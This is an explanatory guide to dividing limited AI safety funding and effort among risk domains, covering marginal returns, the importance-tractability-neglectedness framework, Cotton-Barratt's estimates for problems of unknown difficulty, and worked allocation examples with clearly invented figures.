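# How to divide limited effort among AI safety research and outreach domains under uncertainty

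## The decision and what has to be known to make it

AI safety is the work of reducing the harm that artificial intelligence may do, from fraud and loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons and systems that escape human control. It includes technical research on AI models, policy research, and outreach, which means informing officials and the public and recruiting people into the field. Money and skilled people are scarce, so an organisation with either must decide how to divide them among the risks and the kinds of work that address them. People in the field call this prioritisation.

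Several kinds of organisation face the decision, and they control different resources. Grantmakers allocate money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn on his giving, recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). About $29 million of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Research organisations allocate staff and computing power, but less freely, since an engineer cannot become a biologist within a year. A government institute that tests AI models has to split its testers between areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Regulators have legal powers but a limited number of officials, so time spent questioning one company reduces the time available for others. None of these bodies controls all the effort against AI risk, so the useful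 question for each is what its contribution would change, given what others already do.

### The terms

A *domain* is a class of AI risk, or a line of work against one, that a decision-maker treats as a single item in the allocation. AI-assisted biological weapons could be a domain, and so could interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. *Effort* is the scarce resource being divided, which for an interpretability team may be computing time rather than salaries.

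A *catastrophe* is an outcome above a stated threshold of harm, and the threshold varies by source. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, sets it at more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The survey's accompanying website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the collapse of democratic norms as an example of intangible harm. By this definition, an AI-run cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe.

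The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the effort. If a company would have found and closed a hole in its model's safeguards within a week anyway, a grant to find that hole gets it closed at most a week sooner. The *marginal return* is how much the next unit of effort would reduce the probability of catastrophe or the expected harm. If another $1 million for screening synthetic DNA orders would cut the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic from 2.00% to 1.99% (invented figures), the marginal return is 0.01 percentage points per million dollars.

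*Responsiveness* is the percentage by which a risk falls when the effort spent on reducing it rises by 1%. Economists would call this elasticity. If AI companies spent 1% more on guarding their models against theft and the risk of theft fell by 0.1%, the responsiveness of that risk would be 0.1.

*Diminishing returns* means that each further unit of effort tends to achieve less than the one before. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, attributes this to people taking the best opportunities first. For example, the first team to deliberately attack a new AI model finds the obvious failures, so the tenth team mostly finds the same ones. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns within a problem area most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last. Going from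 $10 million to $20 million would then achieve about as much as going from $1 million to $2 million, at ten times the cost. In very small areas, returns may rise at first.

### The equal-marginal rule

Suppose an organisation has divided its budget among several domains. If the last million dollars in one domain lowers total risk by less than the next million would in another, the organisation should move that million. If returns diminish, each transfer narrows the gap, because the domain that loses money gives up its weakest projects first and the domain that gains money has to fund weaker projects than before. Once the last million lowers risk equally in every funded domain, no further transfer helps. Economists call this the equal-marginal rule. It also implies that a domain should get nothing if even its first million would lower risk by less than that common level.

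The Survival and Flourishing Fund works with the quantities the rule requires. Its evaluators (twelve in 2025) give each application a marginal utility function, a curve showing the value they expect from each additional dollar. They revise these curves as they debate one another. The fund says Tallinn specifies similar curves for how much to defer to each evaluator, and could make final adjustments to the grant amounts.

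Few organisations can write down a marginal return directly. An identity breaks it into parts that they can investigate one at a time:

marginal return = size of risk × responsiveness ÷ effort already spent

To see why it holds, take a domain with a 10% risk, $100 million of existing effort and a responsiveness of 0.05 (invented figures again). Another $1 million raises effort by 1%, which lowers the risk by 0.05% of its value, or 0.005 percentage points. In symbols, with *R* for the risk, *E* for the effort and *ε* for the responsiveness, −d*R*/d*E* = *εR*/*E*. This follows from the definition of *ε* and contains no information about the world. The difficult part is finding the three numbers, and responsiveness is usually the hardest because it depends on what would happen if somebody did more.

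The identity is closely related to a framework that Holden Karnofsky devised around 2013 to compare charitable causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. *ITN framework*, on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, defines importance as the good done per percent of a problem solved, tractability as the percent solved per percent increase in resources, and neglectedness as the percent increase in resources per extra person or dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar.

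The exact ratios matter because the everyday meanings of the three factors overlap. A risk can be both large and easy to reduce because nobody has worked on it, so an evaluator who scores the factors by impression may give credit for the same neglect three times.

Many tractability estimates describe the effect of doubling effort. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that a doubling might cut the damage by 10 to 100% where progress is easy, but by only 1% where it is slow. If responsiveness stays constant as effort rises, a 10% cut per doubling corresponds to a responsiveness of about 0.15 and a 1% cut to about 0.015. So two domains of the same size and funding could differ tenfold in what the next dollar achieves.

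Existing effort counts against a domain only if returns diminish. If returns are constant or increasing, a crowded domain may be the better choice. According to the EA Forum, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have therefore proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a factor for how existing work changes the value of additional work.

### Largest first, and in proportion

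Two simpler policies are popular, but both are flawed. One is to fund the largest risk first. The other is to allocate mitigation effort in proportion to expected harm, which is how Saeri and colleagues summarise the guidance in ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management.

An example with invented numbers shows how much is lost in each case. Domain A carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, others already spend $100 million on it, and its responsiveness is 0.05. Domain B carries a 2% risk, receives $5 million, and has a responsiveness of 0.1. A funder has $10 million to add. By the identity, the next dollar reduces risk eight times as much in B as in A. The table gives the fall in risk, in percentage points, if responsiveness stays constant as spending rises.

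| How the funder divides the $10 million | Fall in A | Fall in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A, the larger risk | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 |
| In proportion to risk: $8.3 million to A, $1.7 million to B | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.097 |
| All to B, the higher marginal return | 0 | 0.208 | 0.208 |

A funder who goes by size alone ignores both the $100 million already in A and how weakly A responds to funding. The equal-marginal rule favours B only for about the first $28 million of new money. After that, the next dollar would do as much in A as in B, so a funder with more to give should divide the rest between them.

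The proportional policy does better when it is applied to everyone's spending together. A already has twenty times B's money for five times B's risk, so a funder who wanted to bring the totals into line would also give all $10 million to B. But the policy still ignores responsiveness. Once every domain receives the same effort per unit of risk, the identity implies that marginal returns vary only with responsiveness. Proportional division is therefore right only if all risks respond equally well to effort, which would be surprising. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts how tractable each risk is, and they say that their ranking therefore rests on perceived danger and not on a cost-benefit analysis, so it is evidence on only one of the three terms.

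### Drawing the domains

People dividing effort among domains have to decide what counts as one domain before they estimate anything. Saeri and colleagues used 24 risks, a scheme that earlier researchers had built from 1,725 risks in 74 frameworks. One survey of research priorities has 105 research areas. The choice of domains can change how effort should be divided, even when people agree on the facts.

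Splitting a domain into equal parts does not change the marginal return on effort, because risk and effort shrink in proportion. If a domain with a 10% risk and $100 million of effort is split into ten, each part has a 1% risk and $10 million, so it looks both smaller and more neglected than the whole. An evaluator who attends mainly to size will rate all ten parts lower than the whole, and one who attends mainly to neglect will rate them higher. The more serious error is to take the risk and effort figures from different definitions of the domain. An advocate who quotes the whole 10% risk from misaligned AI but counts only the $10 million that goes to one technique against it overstates the return tenfold. 80,000 Hours therefore advises evaluators to assess scale and neglectedness together, for the same problem.

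The parts of a real problem are seldom equal, which is a good reason to split it. In an example from 80,000 Hours, malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it. 80,000 Hours warns in the same guide that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing just by redefining it, and that comparing a narrow problem with a broad one is misleading. Among the 24 AI risks, "weapons & cyberattacks" covers both national programmes for autonomous weapons and lone actors who misuse off-the-shelf AI tools. A modest grant might do something about lone actors, such as funding safeguards on public models, but next to nothing about a national weapons programme, so a single figure for the pair would be a poor guide to either.

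Finer domains take more work to assess, however. Saeri and colleagues kept to 24 domains because a finer division would have overburdened their panel. Experts rated only the risks they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each domain. A reasonable compromise is to split only the domains whose parts plainly differ in responsiveness or existing effort.

Categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a biological weapon made with AI help fits two of the 24, "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so anyone who adds up the two risks may count that weapon twice. An evaluator who counts work under only one risk when it reduces several will undervalue it. For example, better protection of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can in principle reduce both weapons risks and loss-of-control risks. Its marginal return is the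 sum of the reductions in every risk it lowers, counting any overlap only once.

Funders also set boundaries between domains when they divide a budget. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. Half would go through a main track, and $2 million to $4 million would go to each of two tracks, for freedom and fairness, and three separate rounds, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Dividing the budget this way brings in evaluators who know the subject, but if the limits hold, it also stops money from moving to where it would achieve more. The limits did not hold in 2025, when evaluators in the freedom track recommended $13.99 million against a planned $2 million to $4 million. The fund reports that evaluators crossed the boundaries between tracks substantially.

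### What to write down first

Five choices come before any estimate, and an organisation should record them, because each can reorder the list of domains.

The first step is to choose which outcome to measure, whether deaths, money, lost rights, or some mixture. Saeri and colleagues put ten areas of harm on one scale but concede that its levels may not be equivalent across areas. For example, the scale puts authoritarian lock-in at the same level as 1 million deaths, though it might belong nearer to 100 million.

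The estimates also depend on the threshold for catastrophe. In a pilot of the survey, the threshold for catastrophic financial loss was $10 billion. The researchers raised it to $100 billion because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion each year and would have counted as near-certain catastrophes. Forecasting tournaments that used far higher thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, well below the panel's figure for any of the 24 risks. Part of that gap may be due to who answered, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

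Work can score only if it produces results within the time horizon. The panel looked five years ahead, to 2030, so a doctoral programme whose first graduates start work in 2032 is worth nothing. Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Cotton-Barratt from the late 2010s, drew the same contrast for research: if AI with general human-level abilities were five years away, researchers should perhaps keep to essentials such as making systems transparent, but if it were thirty years away, they would have time for theory.

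An organisation whose total budget can change substantially, or that can save money for next year, needs a minimum marginal return below which it stops spending, as well as a total. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in 2025 and ended up recommending $34.33 million.

Finally, some items cannot be funded in small amounts. The equal-marginal rule assumes that effort can be moved in small steps, but a laboratory needs premises and a minimum staff, half a computing cluster may be too small for the experiment, and some research is useful only once every part is finished. Funders have to compare such items as whole packages. If a $6 million laboratory would lower a risk by 0.12 percentage points, and the best small projects would together lower it by 0.10 for the same money (invented figures), the laboratory is the better choice. A funder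 with only $5 million and no partner to supply the rest cannot choose it.

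## Estimating what the next unit of effort achieves

The identity for marginal return requires a figure for responsiveness, which nobody has for most AI safety problems. No one knows whether a reliable test for deception in AI models would take $100 million of research or $100 billion. In a series of posts in 2014, Cotton-Barratt started from this kind of ignorance about a problem's difficulty and derived a formula for the value of the next dollar. The formula has the same three parts as the framework of scale (also called importance), tractability and neglectedness.

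### The chance that the next dollar solves the problem

Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, *D*. Work on the problem achieves nothing until the total effort reaches *D*, which solves it completely. He has in mind problems that need solving only once, such as proving a theorem, building an economical fusion reactor or getting a law changed. Giving every child a laptop is different, because it repeats a known step many times and people can estimate the cost from experience.

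Nobody knows *D* in advance, and in the cases that interest him people do not know even its order of magnitude. As a rough test, they would not put more than a 30% probability on any one tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million. The beliefs of someone that unsure spread smoothly over several powers of ten. Cotton-Barratt approximates them with a flat box on a logarithmic scale: between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y*, every doubling is equally likely to contain the answer. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches *z* is then the share of the box that lies below *z*:

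chance of success by *z* = ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by about 0.69 each time the number inside it doubles.

Suppose people have now spent *z* and failed. They have learned that *D* is larger than *z*, so they cut off the lower part of the box and spread the probability over what remains. The chance that one more unit of spending solves the problem becomes 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y*/*z*)). If the problem may turn out to be insoluble, so that the chance of success by *y* is only *p*, the expression shrinks in proportion:

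chance of success from the next unit = *k*/*z*, where *k* = *p* ÷ ln(*y*/*z*)

In an invented example, funders have spent $10 million on a problem and think they have an even chance of solving it before total spending reaches $1 billion. The ratio *y*/*z* is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.6, so *k* is 0.5 ÷ 4.6, or 0.11. The next $1 million therefore has about a 1.1% chance of solving the problem. If they had already spent $100 million and still thought they had an even chance of solving it before total spending grew 100-fold, the next $1 million would have about a 0.11% chance.

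The flat box is a convenience, and a different starting point gives nearly the same answer, also dividing by *z*. Someone with no idea of a problem's scale should hold beliefs about its difficulty that follow a power law. This leads to a chance of α/*z*, where α describes how quickly very high difficulties become less likely. Cotton-Barratt prefers the box because people find it easier to name an upper limit than to choose α.

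Another $100 for fusion research adds to the total spent, so the field will reach whatever sum fusion finally needs slightly sooner. It therefore matters less than it seems that, as Cotton-Barratt agrees, nobody expects that $100 to solve fusion immediately.

### From a chance to a benefit

Most solutions go on being useful for years, and somebody would probably have found them eventually. What the extra dollar buys is therefore mainly an earlier solution. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, begins with a funder who is alone in a field and can spend a dollar either now or next year. If *B* is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, spending the dollar now is worth

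*kB*/*z*

and keeping it for a year earns interest at a rate *i*. The funder should go on spending until the two are equal, which happens when *z* = *kB*/*i*. At 3% interest and with *k* at 1/15, total spending to date should come to about twice the yearly benefit.

The three factors all appear in *kB*/*z*, where *B* is the scale of the problem, 1/*z* is its neglectedness and *k* is its tractability. Cotton-Barratt did not set out to reproduce the framework, and he takes the match as some evidence that the framework is robust. The derivation also quantifies tractability, which the informal versions of the framework did not.

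That number, *k*, can stand in for responsiveness, *ε*. If solving a problem would remove a risk entirely, the next dollar lowers the risk by the size of the risk times *k*/*z*, which is the identity for marginal return with *k* in place of *ε*. An even chance of success before total spending reaches 100 times its current level corresponds to a responsiveness of about 0.11, and a 20% chance before it reaches 800 times corresponds to about 0.03. A safety problem may also have a deadline, because a solution is worthless after the catastrophe. In that case *z* is the total everyone will have spent by the deadline, since the extra dollar helps only if the others' spending would have fallen just short of a solution.

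Safety work may also lower a risk gradually without solving the problem. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how an AI company should divide its computing power among safety research, new capabilities and customers. It treats safety knowledge as a stock that scales down the hazard as it accumulates. Responsiveness applies both to solving a problem and to gradually lowering a risk, but the box model gives a value for it only when the problem can be solved.

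Few funders are alone in a field. For the usual case, Cotton-Barratt recommends a first-pass formula:

value of one extra dollar = *pB* ÷ (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*))

- *B* is the annual benefit of having a solution.
- *R* is what everybody together now spends on the problem each year. (The same letter stood for the risk in the identity.)
- *z* is the total that people have spent so far.
- *y* is some larger total, and only the ratio *y*/*z* matters.
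- *p* is the probability of a solution by the time spending reaches *y*.

The derivation assumes that other funders do not react and that their spending grows at a steady rate *f*. If the solution would have come in a year when the field spends *R*(*n*), an extra dollar today brings it forward by 1/*R*(*n*) of a year, which is worth *B*/*R*(*n*). Under the box model, steady growth in spending makes the chance of success about *pf* ÷ ln(*y*/*z*) every year. Adding up 1/*R*(*n*) over all future years gives about 1/(*fR*). Multiplying this sum by the yearly chance of success cancels *f* and leaves the first-pass formula.

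With steady growth *z* is about *R*/*f*, so the result is larger than *kB*/*z*, and at 5% growth it is twenty times larger. The lone funder was choosing only between this year and next, so the gain was one year's head start, whereas a dollar added to what others spend keeps the field ahead every year until it succeeds. The added dollar also frees a later dollar of someone else's money once the field has its solution, but Cotton-Barratt thinks counting this would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two.

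His worked example is nuclear fusion, and *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* sets out the inputs. A quick search gave $1.5 billion of spending a year, which he raised to $5 billion to cover contributions other than money. The annual benefit of cheap fusion is a guess of $1,000 billion, a little over 1% of the world economy. He puts the chance of success at 50% by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. The value of an extra dollar is then

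(0.5 × $1,000 billion) ÷ ($5 billion × 4.6) ≈ $22

He concludes that the world may be investing far too little in fusion and that a more careful calculation would be worthwhile. His calculation is for society as a whole, so a company would not necessarily earn $22.

Much of the judgment is in estimating *R*. Estimators who follow the guide include unpaid work, allow for differences in talent, and count a fraction of any research that helps by accident. A safety funder would have to decide, for example, what share of an AI company's ordinary engineering counts as work on reliability. The funder would also have to allow for talent, because doubling a field's budget would not double the number of equally good people in it.

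One reader of the guide applied the formula to lobbying rich countries to admit far more migrants. The estimate was about $25 of benefit per dollar, assuming $5 billion a year of existing effort, a benefit of $2,500 billion a year and a 30% chance of success within 400 times the effort to date. The reader warned that the model suits lobbying less well than research, because a law may never pass, whereas somebody usually finds a discoverable fact eventually. Outreach on AI policy has the same difficulty. If nobody else would ever have won a reform, the benefit of winning it lasts much longer than the few months or years by which extra funding speeds up a discovery.

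### Why errors about difficulty matter less

The amount of work remaining is the least known input, but the formula takes its logarithm, so large errors in it have a limited effect on the estimate. If fusion needs 10,000 times the spending to date for an even chance of success, rather than 100 times, the logarithm rises from 4.6 to 9.2 and the estimate halves, from $22 to $11. If the annual benefit were too high by a factor of 100, correcting it would reduce the estimate from $22 to 22 cents, and fusion research would lose money. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, because the logarithm can hardly change the answer by more than a factor of about ten.

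An estimate for anti-ageing research, posted under the guide, shows the same thing. Its author thought a 20% chance of success would take between 10 and 10,000 times the effort to date, and settled on 300. Across that thousandfold range, the result changes only by a factor of four. The author put current spending at $1 billion a year but said this could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which would change the result by the same factor. If success would add 250 million years of healthy life annually, these inputs imply a cost of about $114 per year of healthy life. The author said an earlier attempt had come out a couple of orders of magnitude better, presumably because they were more optimistic then.

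Cotton-Barratt expects his modelling assumptions to add at most a factor of two or three of error in most cases. If so, the inputs are usually the larger source of error, and a safety funder should spend more time estimating the size of a risk and the money already going to it than estimating how hard the problem is.

However, the logarithm reduces the effect of errors only in the ratio *y*/*z*. The probability *p* enters the formula directly, so an estimate that assigns a 50% chance to a problem that is in fact impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, is worthless. A problem can also be soluble but out of reach for now, like sending people to other stars, and Cotton-Barratt adds a multiplier for that case. The guide restricts the simple formula to problems that people could plausibly solve within a decade or two. The logarithm also helps less when a solution seems close. If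 people think that spending has only to double, a twofold error in that figure halves the estimate, as a hundredfold error did for fusion.

### From one problem to a whole field

A domain such as interpretability contains many problems, and money spent on it solves only some of them. For such fields, Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns", which says that total benefit grows with the logarithm of the resources spent, over a reasonable range. He compares it with Moore's law, as a good first approximation to how things behave. 80,000 Hours also expects logarithmic returns.

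The reasoning is simplest if researchers tackle the easiest problems first. Suppose a hypothetical field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, all equally valuable. The first $10 million solves ten problems, the next $100 million solves ten more, and the last ten take another $1 billion, so each group costs ten times as much as the one before for the same benefit.

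Cotton-Barratt needs three conditions for this. The problems' difficulties must be spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten. Hard problems must not be systematically more or less valuable than easy ones. No single discovery can be worth far more than the next best, because the field's returns would then jump when somebody made it. AI safety may well fail the last condition. If one method for keeping advanced AI under control would be worth more than everything else in the field, the model of a single problem of unknown difficulty fits better.

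Researchers do not know in advance how hard each problem is, so they cannot really work in order of difficulty. Cotton-Barratt therefore compared well-informed researchers, who always choose the problem with the most benefit per dollar, with ignorant ones, who work on every problem at once. Both produce roughly logarithmic returns, though returns fall more slowly for the ignorant researchers. One of his spreadsheets models a field with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under the logarithmic law, raising spending from 200 units to 1,000 should cut the marginal return to a fifth. When researchers work on all the problems at once, it falls to about a quarter. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, when 81 of the 100 problems have been solved, it falls by a factor of 1.4 instead of the 2 expected under the law. He suspects that this slower decline is an artefact, because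 it comes from effort concentrating on the few problems left, and real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

The evidence for the law comes mostly from science and industry. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources spent on them grow exponentially, as they would if returns were logarithmic. US regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt concedes that this may not be only because the easy targets have run out. He also points to manufacturing, where costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. This follows from the law if firms learn in proportion to what they make and their improvements compound.

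None of these cases is about preventing a disaster, and a count of drugs or discoveries leaves out how much each one achieved. Whether returns diminish can even depend on the choice of unit. In the discussion under *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an essay on the EA Forum, its author discusses a study of research productivity in computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so returns have fallen steeply if the unit is a doubling. But a chip now has about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds some 58,000 times as many per year. A funder who cares about percentage points of risk should look for evidence measured in that unit, and there is hardly any.

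When a field has a record of progress, the law makes that record easy to use. In Cotton-Barratt's example, spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by about 6 months a decade, so each 3% increase in resources goes with about 0.6 months of extra healthy life. An AI safety funder could make the same estimate for any risk with a long enough record, if other causes of the change could be excluded.

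### Fields where the curve has another shape

New fields often depart from the logarithmic law. The sociologist Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature scientific fields, but with the square root in young ones. Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting contributors is a good measure of progress. If the pattern holds for progress too, doubling the effort in a field as young as AI safety would lower the marginal return by about 29%, rather than halving it as the logarithmic law predicts.

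In the newest fields, returns may rise before they fall. saulius (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, reached this view after studying overlooked harms to animals, such as the use of live fish as bait. Hardly anyone worked on these problems, which counts in their favour under the framework. But somebody would first have had to build the knowledge, start an organisation staffed by beginners, and persuade donors to care about a problem they had never heard of. The formula can't be applied to a field with no existing effort, because any spending would be an infinite percentage increase.

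In the discussion under that post, saulius quotes William MacAskill, who describes the resulting curve as S-shaped. MacAskill argues that if nobody had ever discussed AI risk and people suddenly became worried about it, they would not know what to do, and the early money would go into finding out. He concludes that funders should avoid spreading their money across too many areas and should follow through where they have already paid the set-up costs. Another participant suggests measuring neglectedness for an investment of a stated size, because a large grant may cover the set-up costs where a small one would not.

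*Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns* (Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2008) works out how to divide a budget among projects whose returns to extra funding increase over some range. It finds that a small budget should go entirely to one project. As the budget grows past a threshold, the amount a project should receive can jump or even fall. Once the budget is large enough, every project should receive more as the budget grows. In an invented example, two identical projects each achieve 1 unit of benefit with $1 million, 6 with $2 million, 9 with $3 million and 10 with $4 million. A funder with $3 million should give it all to one project, for 9 units, because splitting it two to one achieves only 7. A funder with $4 million should give each project $2 million, for 12 units, so the first project receives $1 million less than it would from the smaller budget.

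Political work seems to be an extreme case, because a bill that is one vote short achieves nothing. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* notes that if everyone knew how each legislator would vote, persuading one more would be worthless unless that vote produced the majority. Because campaigners don't know the count, the expected value of their work rises gradually with effort, as it does for research when *D* is uncertain. A modest grant to a close campaign can therefore still be worth making.

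Late in a field's life, returns may diminish faster than logarithmically because people run out of worthwhile problems. The logarithmic law must also fail eventually, because a logarithm rises without limit but a risk cannot fall below zero. A known but slow solution changes the curve too. If engineers could certainly secure a system by spending $100 million to rewrite all its code, research into a quicker way has uncertain returns until spending reaches about that amount, when success becomes almost certain.

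Even in the middle of a field's life, the logarithm is only one possibility. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, another EA Forum post, derives the curve from the opportunities that a funder has. Let *q* be the good that an opportunity does per dollar, and suppose that the amount of money a funder can spend at each level of *q* is proportional to 1/*q*^*m*, with *m* greater than 1. There is then little room at the top and a great deal at the bottom. If the funder takes the best opportunities first, the marginal return falls in proportion to total spending raised to the power −*η*, where

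*η* = 1 ÷ (*m* − 1)

When *m* is 2, *η* is 1 and returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's field of 100 problems. When *m* is larger, mediocre opportunities are more plentiful relative to good ones, so the marginal return falls more slowly as the funder spends more. According to the post, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy treated its returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default but used an *η* of 0.375 for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mainly recommends health programmes. With that value, doubling spending lowers the marginal return by 23%.

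Cotton-Barratt replied that he still favoured his own assumption for the difficulty of research breakthroughs. He thought an assumption closer to the post's might suit a research funder, because there could be lots of mediocre research to fund, especially once the funder advertises. He also suggested that if other donors have already taken all the best opportunities, those that remain may be about equally good, which would make the curve nearly flat.

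### Scoring the three factors twice

Many people use the framework without this arithmetic, scoring each domain on scale, tractability and neglectedness. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance neglectedness tractability* credits Robert Wiblin with the objection that such scores can count the same neglect more than once. A domain with a tenth of another's funding should get ten times the credit for neglect, but counting the funding gap again under tractability could make that a hundred times.

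The formula avoids this by measuring tractability per percentage increase in effort, which removes the effect of a small budget. Evaluators who prefer scores can get most of the benefit by rewording the question to ask how easy the problem would be compared with others that receive the same funding, and how much harm it would do if nobody worked on it.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that when the three factors are given precise, idealised definitions, their product is the expected value, so they stop being shortcuts. He also argues that existing spending is a poor guide to the value of the next dollar, because curves of diminishing returns differ in both scale and shape. Both points are fair. An evaluator who can directly estimate what a grant would achieve doesn't need the three factors, which are most useful in domains where nobody can make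 that estimate.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* adds an objection that holds even if returns diminish everywhere. If every other funder is well informed, shares an organisation's values and follows the equal-marginal rule, they will have moved money until the marginal return is the same in every domain they fund. Low funding then doesn't help predict where the next dollar does most, and the domains with no funding will be the worst, which is why nobody funds them. Real funders are less consistent, but they often know something that an outsider does not. If two risks look equally large and tractable but one attracts far less money, funders may have noticed that the less-funded one is hard to reduce.

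An evaluator should expect neglected domains to be somewhat less tractable than they look, and should ask why others stay away. The essay recommends looking for domains that others neglect for reasons unrelated to impact, such as different values. Companies have little commercial reason to protect people who will never be their customers, so low company spending on a risk to those people is weak evidence that the risk is hard to reduce.

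### Dividing $60 million among four domains

In an invented example, a funder has $60 million to divide among four candidate domains. One is policy outreach against racing, which means persuading officials to discourage companies and governments from neglecting safety to get ahead of their rivals. The 3% for this domain is the risk from racing that is not already counted under the other three.

| Domain | Risk of catastrophe | Responsiveness | Existing spending | Marginal return (percentage points per $1 million) |
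|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 2% | 0.10 | $100 million | 0.0020 |
| Loss of control | 5% | 0.04 | $200 million | 0.0010 |
| Cyberattack | 4% | 0.10 | $1,000 million | 0.0004 |
| Policy outreach against racing | 3% | 0.03 | $30 million | 0.0030 |

Loss of control ranks first by size of risk, and biological misuse ranks last. Biological misuse and cyberattack tie for first on responsiveness, and outreach ranks last. Outreach has the highest marginal return and cyberattack the lowest. The informal framework could not rank the four domains, because each is worse than every other on at least one of size, responsiveness and neglect.

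Work against cyberattack reduces little risk per dollar only because it is expensive. Doubling the effort would remove about 0.28 percentage points of risk, more than doubling the effort in any other domain, but it would cost $1 billion. A funder who compares domains by the effect of doubling effort would therefore mistakenly put cyberattack first.

The marginal returns in the table hold only for the first dollars. If returns are logarithmic, the risk that an extra amount *x* removes is

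risk × responsiveness × ln(1 + *x* ÷ existing spending)

and the marginal return falls as *x* grows. The funder should start with outreach, where the first $15 million brings the marginal return down from 0.0030 to 0.0020. At that point biological misuse is equally good, and the remaining $45 million should go to both, in amounts that keep their returns equal. The funder ends up giving about $31 million to biological misuse and $29 million to outreach. The last million in each removes about 0.0015 percentage points, which is still more than the first million would remove in loss of control.

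| How the funder divides the $60 million | Risk removed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All to loss of control, the largest risk | 0.052 |
| In proportion to risk, across all four | 0.076 |
| All to outreach, the highest initial marginal return | 0.099 |
| $31 million to biological misuse, $29 million to outreach | 0.115 |

The best division removes more than twice as much risk as funding only the largest risk, and about 1.5 times as much as dividing the budget proportionally. It also beats giving everything to outreach, because once outreach has the whole budget, another million dollars there would achieve only a third of what the first million did. Loss of control gets nothing from this funder, even though it is the largest risk. It would start to receive money if the budget were above $160 million, and cyberattack if it were above about $895 million.

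If outreach had a minimum viable size, the division would change but the result would not change much. If outreach could use the money only for a single $40 million campaign, the funder should pay for the campaign and give the other $20 million to biological misuse, which would remove 0.113 percentage points. A $30 million budget could not cover the campaign, so all the money should go to biological misuse.

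The shape of the curve has a larger effect on where the money goes. With the same starting figures but an *η* of 0.375 in every domain, the next dollar would keep achieving more in outreach for much longer, and the funder should give outreach about $59 million and biological misuse about $1 million. Yet a funder who wrongly assumed logarithmic returns and kept the $31 million and $29 million split would lose only about 5% of the achievable reduction. Giving outreach $59 million when returns are logarithmic would lose about 13%.

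## Counting existing effort and predicting how others react

The formula for marginal return divides by existing effort, so if a domain receives twice what a funder thinks, the next dollar achieves half as much as the funder expects. The funder has to estimate existing effort from grant lists, staff pages and publications, none of which is complete, and then predict how other funders will respond to the new money.

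### Money

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, lists thirteen philanthropic funders as of 1 November 2026. Manifund tries to count only grants for AI safety and warns that the numbers are often best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
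| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others together | 32 | 138 |
| Sum | 566 | 1,852 |

On these figures, philanthropic funding more than triples in a year. If returns are logarithmic and a domain's funding grows at the same rate, the next dollar there achieves less than a third of what it did in 2025. A funder who divides by last year's spending will therefore overrate every domain, and misrank them if some have grown faster than others. Much more money may follow. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts from an estimate that philanthropists could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes, and models how much of that might reach AI safety.

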